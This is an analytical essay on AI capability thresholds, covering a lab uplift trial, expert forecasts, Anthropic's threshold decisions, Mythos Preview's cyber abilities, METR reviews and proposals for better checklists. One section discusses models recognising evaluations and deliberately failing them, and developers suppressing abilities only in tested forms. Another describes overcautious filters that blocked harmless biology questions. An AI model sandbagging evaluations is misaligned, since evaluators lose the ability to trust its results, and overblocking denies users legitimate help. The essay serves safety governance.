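Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to be meaningful. AI appeared to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

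The two groups differed more in how far they got. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers built a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. Its results suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

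### How both results can be true

The virology test is a component test. Specialists wrote its questions in technical language, and each question describes the problem clearly, whereas a beginner in the lab has to notice the problem, describe it and recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and that participants struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

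Practice with the models did not obviously solve this. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the AI group thought AI was less useful in the eighth week than in the second. The internet group meanwhile grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Help with one step also changes the final result very little when most people fail at other steps. The success rate for growing cells was about 1.24 times as high with AI as without it. If AI had helped with that task alone, the share of people finishing everything would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person in a group of 77.

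The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of that size, or even one several times larger. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The study was also not designed to test whether people could obtain the materials and equipment, which the researchers supplied, or combine the tasks into one project. The participants were beginners, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI helps people with training, who can ask better questions and spot mistakes. The models used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

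### Experts were wrong in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the predictions with what happened.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
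| 30 forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and then overestimated how much it would help with lab work. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors in both forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although 17 people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

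The later survey also casts doubt on the milestone itself. In the first survey, the median expert expected the risk of an epidemic to rise fivefold once AI matched the top virologists. AI had done so by the second survey, yet the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after forecasters learned the trial's result. The second survey used a different panel and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that forecasters no longer saw troubleshooting knowledge as the limiting factor, at least for beginners.

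The forecasters still treated the laboratory trial as informative. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised their estimate of the risk to 0.7%. They expected the real success rate with AI to be only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters had badly misjudged the virology test, so these low figures deserve some suspicion too.

### Anthropic's biology decisions

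In 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it was unsure whether the model had reached the relevant threshold. The trial is a rare check on that decision, because the beginners used models from the Opus 4 series, among others. It found no significant benefit, so the decision may have been a false alarm, at least for beginners. The precaution was still reasonable, because missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm and the trial could not rule out a doubling of the odds.

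By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of the company's biology thresholds, which concerns known weapons. Two months later it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest released model, had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons.

The evidence for the second decision included an exercise that gave specialists 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

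Mowshowitz agrees that the model was probably below the threshold but objects that Anthropic did not say what result would have crossed it. The objection is fair because one of these measures had nearly doubled within months, and readers cannot tell how much further it may rise before reaching the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of testing would give warning of a sudden jump in capability. Each new model does a little better but still fails in familiar ways, until somebody finds a way around those failures. A feasibility score could stay low for several models and then rise quickly, as completion rates do in other tasks where many steps must all succeed.

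Anthropic had also changed the higher threshold earlier in the year. It had covered models that significantly help people create new weapons, and now covers only models that can replace a scarce specialist. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls this a strictly harder test to meet and points out that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the model's system card, the safety document published at its release. The new wording removes a source of false alarms if scarce expertise is the main barrier to creating such weapons, but otherwise it can miss dangerous models.

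A threshold also gives little protection if the safeguards behind it fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A step change of the kind Mowshowitz describes had already happened in cybersecurity. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

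Sceptics soon argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) nevertheless quoted one person who said that Mythos found more flaws with less detailed instructions, which lowers the barrier for users. The same month, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber model was as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws.

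The most careful public assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It separately considers two abilities that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program, and exploiting a known flaw to make the program do something it should not.

Epoch AI measured exploitation by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index and comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI traces part of the earlier disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so two strong models could both score about 95% even if one was far better. The gap became clear only when researchers used newer, harder benchmarks.

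The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models given the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this work is that it raises fewer false alarms than its predecessors and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

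Tests of whole attacks support the finding on exploitation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

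### Had any threshold anticipated it?

Anthropic's thresholds gave no warning of Mythos Preview's cyberattack capabilities, because its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Its managers restricted the model after seeing what it could do, which the policy allowed but did not require. In the terms used for older roadmaps, cyberattacks were an omission. Anthropic did not add a threshold for them afterwards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that the company's August report still leaves cyber risks out of the main dangers it covers, but he accepts that there is an argument for doing so if they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

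OpenAI's framework had described the danger in 2025. The abilities CSIS reports in Mythos Preview come close to the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks, though whether the model fully met it depends on how well protected the target systems were and how much direction people gave it. But the framework applied only to OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI confirmed a Critical rating for one of them, Astra, about five months after Anthropic's announcement.

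Neither company had published a date that anyone could check, so the trend is the only forecast available. It implied that a model as good at exploitation as Mythos Preview would arrive in about November 2026. A developer who had timed its safeguards to the trend would have been seven months late. Even the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy might not have been enough. It would have lasted about 10 months at the normal rate of progress, so a jump of seven months would have used up most of it, and a jump of 13 months, the top of Epoch AI's range, would have used up all of it.

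Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given the model's size and the time since its predecessors. On that view, someone who knew that Anthropic was about to train a much larger model could have predicted the jump. The warning sign was the company's renewed ability to build larger models, which none of the three lists of dangerous abilities includes.

### Tests of automated AI research

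In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. An outside evaluation, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that releasing the model was right but that the process behind the decision "is breaking down".

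Anthropic justified its next releases partly by comparing them with models it already had. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded in May that the model did not go beyond what Anthropic's most capable model could already do. This is a quick and sensible way to clear a weaker model, but it doesn't help with the strongest one, because no earlier model is as capable.

For that model, Anthropic had relied on tests in which AI attempts predefined research tasks. By August the best of these tests had saturated. Such a test can show that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much, so it stops being useful just when a threshold is close. Anthropic turned to estimates of how much AI was speeding up its own work, which corresponded to the second half of its threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

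In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less confident in a private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

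METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was the eleven-week study that found progress on well-defined tasks running at about twice its earlier pace, though that figure depends heavily on how one measures progress.

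| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Staff members' own sense of how much faster they work | About 12 times |

METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Applied to its main figure, this gives

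1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

AI alone may have made progress 1.7 times as fast, while all causes together made it 1.9 times as fast. Both estimates are too uncertain to show whether progress has passed a threshold of exactly 2, which would require far more precision than anyone can yet achieve. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the rest of research.

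Four days after METR's publications, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that it did not trigger the AI research threshold. Mowshowitz accepted the biology decision but objected strongly to this one. By the end of the month, Anthropic had declared the threshold met because it expected a doubling. It had clarified the definition in April and July, so by November the test, the evidence and the wording all differed from February's.

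Some of this was unavoidable, since a company cannot keep using a test that every new model passes. But outsiders could not easily tell whether the model or the standard had changed. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR regretted that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because planners in older fields often missed the obstacle that eventually delayed them. But it is a good reason not to count on a bottleneck.

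### Late warnings and false alarms

Safeguards also produce false alarms every day. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters cautiously, so questions on some topics went to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but put all diversions at less than 5% of sessions. In biology, the filters could catch a question as basic as what biology is. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic had evidently concluded that most of them were unnecessary.

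Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that Anthropic planned, as a safeguard, to weaken Fable 5's answers to some requests for help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after a furious reaction, and users now see when their request goes to a weaker model.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Experts' date for the virology milestone | More than five years too late |
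| Extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Perhaps a false alarm, for beginners |
| Forecasts of the laboratory trial | False alarm: a large benefit expected, none detected |
| Restriction of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | In time, but without a threshold |
| First biology filters on Fable 5 | Mostly false alarms |
| AI research threshold, November 2026 | Possibly four months late |

The false alarms so far have done little harm. They annoyed users and delayed some legitimate research, and Anthropic corrected the worst within weeks. Nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to a late warning, so we cannot tell whether the missed dates mattered. We also cannot conclude that the Mythos alarm was false, because organisations spent the months of restricted access repairing the flaws that attackers would have used.

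People who think the system worked can point out that Anthropic acted before it had proof of danger. It added safeguards to Opus 4 while still uncertain whether the model needed them, withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and gave Mythos 5 the safeguards for both biology thresholds although it had concluded that the model met only the lower one. A precautionary system should act this way when a danger is hard to measure and could do serious harm if missed.

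Critics see the same decisions as a sign that the thresholds do little. The news site gentic.news argues that setting a threshold at the point of real danger biases a developer towards finding that a model has not crossed it, because ambiguous evidence is treated as a no. Mowshowitz describes the close calls as "a function of vibes", in which staff gather a lot of data and then decide by feel. The reworded biology threshold and the August report's "not yet by a factor of 2" both fit this complaint.

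The two views can be reconciled. In all three precautionary cases, managers acted without first establishing that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. For AI research, a declaration had to wait until an estimate reached a particular number, and it came months after outsiders thought that number plausible. The good decisions are therefore better evidence of the managers' caution than of the checklist's value, and a more hurried company could have used the same checklist to justify waiting. Mowshowitz, despite complaining about vibes, thinks most of Anthropic's decisions have been good.

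## What would make a capability checklist more reliable?

Seven changes would each have caught an error that planners or AI developers have made, and most take little effort. The most useful is probably to write down in advance which result would change the conclusion, because Anthropic redefined two of its thresholds while its models were approaching them. Even a perfect checklist helps only if somebody has to act on it, and developers can still rewrite their own commitments.

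Nobody appears to have tested these changes on a capability checklist. The next best option is to check which past errors each change would have caught. This makes the changes look somewhat better than they are, since it is easy to design a remedy for an error that has already happened.

### What belongs on the list

Developers should list alternative routes to each item and describe the item by its effect, not by one method of achieving it. Chip planners expected to need EUV machines about nine years before they did, partly because they gave little attention to ways to get more out of the older light. They avoided this mistake with the gate insulator by specifying an electrical effect and leaving the material open. Listing more routes requires more testing, since five items with three routes each need 15 tests. Developers also can't list a route nobody has thought of, and adding many far-fetched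 ones will cause constant false alarms.

The list also needs some probability set aside for whatever it leaves out, as in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. All four historical lists omitted or played down something important, so a reserve of a few percent is hard to defend. A forgotten requirement means a danger will arrive later than the list implies, but a forgotten route to that danger means it may arrive sooner, so a developer needs a reserve for each. Reserves are easy to add, but they don't help testers decide where to look, and a developer could abuse them by arguing that something is bound to be missing and the model is therefore safe.

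A checklist should mark each item as solved, in progress or having no known solution, as the chip tables do with white, yellow and red cells. Such marks would have helped readers of the 2008 brain emulation roadmap, whose conclusion omitted its hardest unsolved problem. Marking items takes little work, but people may read "no known solution" as "a long way off". Most experts expected AI to pass the virology milestone after 2030, but it did so within months of the survey. Each mark on a list of dangers should therefore include the date it was last checked.

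### What counts as a result

Developers should pair component tests with end-to-end tests and uplift studies. Anyone who saw only o3's virology score would probably have overestimated how much it helps beginners in a laboratory. At ITER, 33 completed milestones did not reveal the welding problem, but trying early to join two full-size vessel sectors might have.

Uplift studies are too slow to repeat for every model. A faster approach is to run component tests on every model, end-to-end tests on any model that exceeds a warning score, and an uplift study perhaps once a year. The results may conflict, and managers may then rely on whichever result they prefer.

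Developers should write down beforehand what result would change the verdict, and which test counts if the tests disagree. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, as GovAI describes it, a model reached the lower of two AI research thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold later that month and kept only a version of the higher one, which left readers without the standard they had been using.

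Fixed rules make it harder for developers to adapt when tests go out of date. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. A reasonable compromise is to let developers change a rule but require them to publish the verdict under both the old and the new rule for the next two or three models. This fails if the old test has saturated, or if the developer sets a standard it expects no model to reach.

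### Scoring the forecasts and revising the list

Developers should also attach dated probabilities to the items, so that somebody can score them later. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives each of 100 forecasts a 90% chance and half come true, roughly as happened to Kahn and Wiener. The average score is

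0.5 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.41.

Someone who had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Regular scoring would have exposed this overconfidence long before 2000.

Anthropic already does something similar for its safety work. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its filters on biological and chemical weapons that would find at least as many weaknesses as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027, "moderate confidence" of success, and a completion date of 6 October 2026. This is most of what a scorer needs, but "moderate" could mean 50%, which would score 0.25, or 70%, which would score 0.09. Anthropic also graded its own result, and the goal concerned a safeguard it was building rather than a danger it was watching for.

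Scoring forecasts is easy, but it takes many of them to separate skill from luck. A calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance could easily see anywhere from five to nine of them happen. Developers would have to pool their forecasts to learn much within a few years.

A capability checklist would be more reliable if people who did not write it revised it on a fixed schedule. In 2005, a year after Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz processor, the chip planners raised their clock speed forecasts. People who had not made the earlier forecasts would have had less reason to defend the old assumptions. Nobody outside Anthropic revises the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside reviewers may comment on the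 company's risk reports, and a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures.

Outside revisers need time and access to confidential evidence, and they may understand the technology less well than insiders do. Frequent changes also make a list hard to score. For example, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Revising twice a year and labelling each change as stricter or looser would make it easier to see which way the thresholds were moving.

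### The canaries method

A developer with a long list also has to decide which items to watch most closely. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to choose. They call an early warning sign a canary, after the birds miners used to detect bad air.

The organisers first pick an event they are worried about and ask experts what stands in its way. They ask questions that each expert can answer from their own work, so a machine learning researcher describes the limitations of current methods, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. A milestone is a canary, or early warning sign, if many arrows leave it or if it is the only way to reach something important.

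Suppose better memory would allow a model to learn continually, update old beliefs and use changing data, while better grammar would allow only better translation. On a map with arrows from each capability to the ones it enables, memory has three outgoing arrows and grammar has one, so memory is the better "canary", or early warning sign. This method would have helped with Anthropic's decisions about hacking, because a map that started from cyberattacks would have put cyberattacks on the list. But the organisers have to choose which event to map before they start, so the method cannot reveal a danger nobody has thought to ask about.

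Nobody appears to have tested whether these maps give correct warnings. An earlier workshop version, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, reports an initial implementation, and the 2021 paper calls the method a prototype. Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts for their main example, AI that matches an average adult at economically relevant tasks, but drew the arrows themselves. The later book chapter, also called *Artificial Canaries*, leaves testing to future work.

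Events since then allow a rough check of that example. One proposed canary was the ability to form abstract, separate representations of things, which was supposed to lead to mathematical reasoning. AI now proves major theorems, but researchers still argue about whether models form such representations, so anyone watching for this canary would have struggled to say when it appeared. Another was flexible memory, which was supposed to lead to continual learning. Models still lack human-level continual learning, but they have advanced in mathematics without it. A canary therefore has to be observable and appear long enough before the danger for people to act.

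### A worked checklist for automated AI research

Most of these changes fit on a single page. The checklist below covers one goal: AI that, by the end of 2027, could replace nearly all of a company's researchers and engineers at no more than five times their cost. This goal is close to the staff-replacement half of Anthropic's threshold. All the numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Item | Mark, December 2026 | Routes | Chance by end of 2027, if the items above are met |
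|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks that take a person a few hours | Solved | Already achieved | 1.0 |
| Projects that take a person a month | In progress | One agent works throughout, or many agents share the work | 0.8 |
| Judging results that no automatic test can score | In progress | The model learns judgment, or researchers devise automatic scores | 0.65 |
| Choosing worthwhile questions | No known solution | The model learns to choose, or it tries huge numbers of ideas cheaply | 0.6 |
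| Cost within five times that of the staff | In progress | Cheaper models, or cheaper chips | 0.95 |

Each figure combines the routes. For judging results, the first route has a 50% chance, and the second has a 30% chance if the first fails, which gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.65. The chance of meeting every item is

1.0 × 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.95 ≈ 0.30.

The developer then allows a 20% chance that the goal needs something else that will not be ready, which lowers the result to 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24. Finally, it allows a 5% chance that a route nobody listed will succeed even if the listed ones fail:

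1 − (0.76 × 0.95) ≈ 0.28.

Spread evenly over the 13 months to the end of 2027, this is about 2.5% a month.

The trigger comes next. The developer decides to start building safeguards once there is more than a 10% chance that the ability will arrive before they are ready. This suits someone who thinks that being late is nine times as costly as being early. If the safeguards take four months to build, the chance is

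1 − 0.975⁴ ≈ 9.6%,

so the developer would wait. But Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Adding seven months as a safety margin gives

1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 24%,

so the developer would start at once. Lowering the chance for every unsolved item by ten percentage points reduces this to about 15%, still above the trigger. The decision therefore does not depend on the exact numbers, although it does depend on the margin. The weakest assumption is probably the even spread, because new abilities often arrive in jumps.

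The developer also writes down which results would require the safeguards to be running before it uses another model for research. Either of two would be enough:

- Outside researchers find that a model completes 10% of a hidden set of month-long projects.
- The central estimate of how much faster AI progress has become reaches 1.4.

The project score is low because completion rates can rise suddenly, as they did for the freelance projects. The speed-up figure allows for measurement error. In METR's main analysis of Anthropic, the top of the range was about 1.5 times the central estimate, so if the central estimate is 1.4, the true figure could already be 2. Anthropic's private estimate in August 2026 was just below 2, which would have comfortably passed this trigger at least three months before the company declared its own threshold met.

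### Training to the test, hidden abilities and misuse

Developers may train a model specifically for the tests on a checklist. On most benchmarks they would do this to raise the score, but on a list of dangerous abilities a falsely high score would only cause a false alarm. They would be more tempted to lower the score by removing an ability only in the exact form the test measures. Outside evaluators can make this harder by keeping their questions secret and by retraining a copy of the model to see whether the ability returns, though retraining requires access that developers may refuse.

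Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model recognises each test 80% of the time, independently, and deliberately fails those it recognises, it has only about a 1% chance of recognising all 20 tests in a series (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01), so its results would look suspiciously uneven. But if all 20 share a recognisable format, the model could fail every one. Developers can compare test results with what the model does in ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. For AI research, they can also measure the pace of the company's own work directly. Relying on real use works less well for weapons capabilities, because developers want to detect those before anyone uses them.

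A detailed list of routes to a weapon could help an attacker, and a map of AI milestones could help a developer go faster. Cremer and Whittlestone think the benefits of public debate outweigh the second risk. For weapons, it is safer to publish the thresholds, decision rules and scores, and to give the routes only to evaluators and governments. A developer could leave a sealed copy of the list with an outside body, which could later confirm that nobody had changed it. The public would then have to trust a few people, as readers of METR's study of Anthropic already do.

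### Commitments that a developer can drop

A better checklist does not help if the developer can drop the commitment attached to it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

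GovAI's analysts are more sympathetic. They note that the old promise was already conditional, since a footnote let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could have forced very burdensome measures or even a pause. The analysts concluded that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow, though they still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

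The incentive argument also applies to the remedies above. The more a threshold's consequences burden a developer, the more tempting it is to redefine the threshold so that it hasn't been met. Rules set in advance only make this easier to see. Smaller steps would reduce the temptation, because declaring each threshold met would burden the developer less. Anthropic's policy notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences.

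In November 2026 Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met, the first serious test of its new policy. The plans attached to that threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development and systematic checks of its models' behaviour, but not a pause. Zinner notes that Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company paused the general release of new models and delayed training its next one by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company's managers decided how much to slow down and for how long. Amodei described the training delay as voluntary and said that no incident had prompted it.

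Amodei now warns that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He wants government agencies, or testers they license, to examine every frontier model for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. The government could then block a model's release or its use inside the company, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.

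Amodei has an interest in such a law, since it would impose on Anthropic's rivals the burdens that Anthropic now bears alone. But the argument does not depend on his motives, and the February change supports it. Anthropic said it made that change because its competitors might not follow the same rules, and a law that bound every developer would remove that reason. Outside testers would also make several of the other remedies possible, because they, rather than the developer, would hold the hidden tests, score the forecasts and check whether a definition had changed.

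Legislators may write a list into law and then fail to update it, which would leave its omissions in place. A safer law would require the procedure, including rules set in advance and regular revision, and let the testers choose the items. The United States may not have such a law for some time. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

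### Trends in general ability and fixed waiting periods

Developers could avoid most of these arguments about items and routes by acting on general ability, for example by adding safeguards whenever a broad index of AI performance rose by a set amount. This would have covered hacking, which Anthropic's list omitted, and general improvement is hard to hide. But general ability is a poor guide to any particular danger, as the laboratory trial showed, and AI systems keep reaching the top scores on the tests behind such an index.

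People can also disagree about what trends show. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's November report as showing that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models of 15 July had not passed it. Both could be right, since the two judgments are nearly four months apart. The measurements also arrive late. Anthropic told investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

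A fixed waiting period needs no measurement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days, as an experiment, before using it in research to improve later models. For legislation, Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days for much stronger models. The length of the wait determines which tests people can finish. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so 14 days is enough for component tests. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and METR's study of Anthropic took eleven, so an uplift study would need a wait closer to Amodei's range.

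A wait also holds research back more as progress speeds up. If a company trains four such models a year, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of research for 56 days of the year, and a 75-day wait for 300 days. At eight models a year, a 75-day wait would be longer than the gap between models. People who want a speed limit may want this effect, but a company that waited alone would soon fall behind. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

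A mandatory wait does nothing by itself, because a developer could let 90 days pass without running a useful test. Someone also has to decide which models are strong enough to require a wait, which brings back the problem of setting a threshold. The alternatives therefore work best alongside a checklist. A sudden rise in general ability can prompt a search for unlisted dangers, and the wait gives testers time to check for the listed ones.
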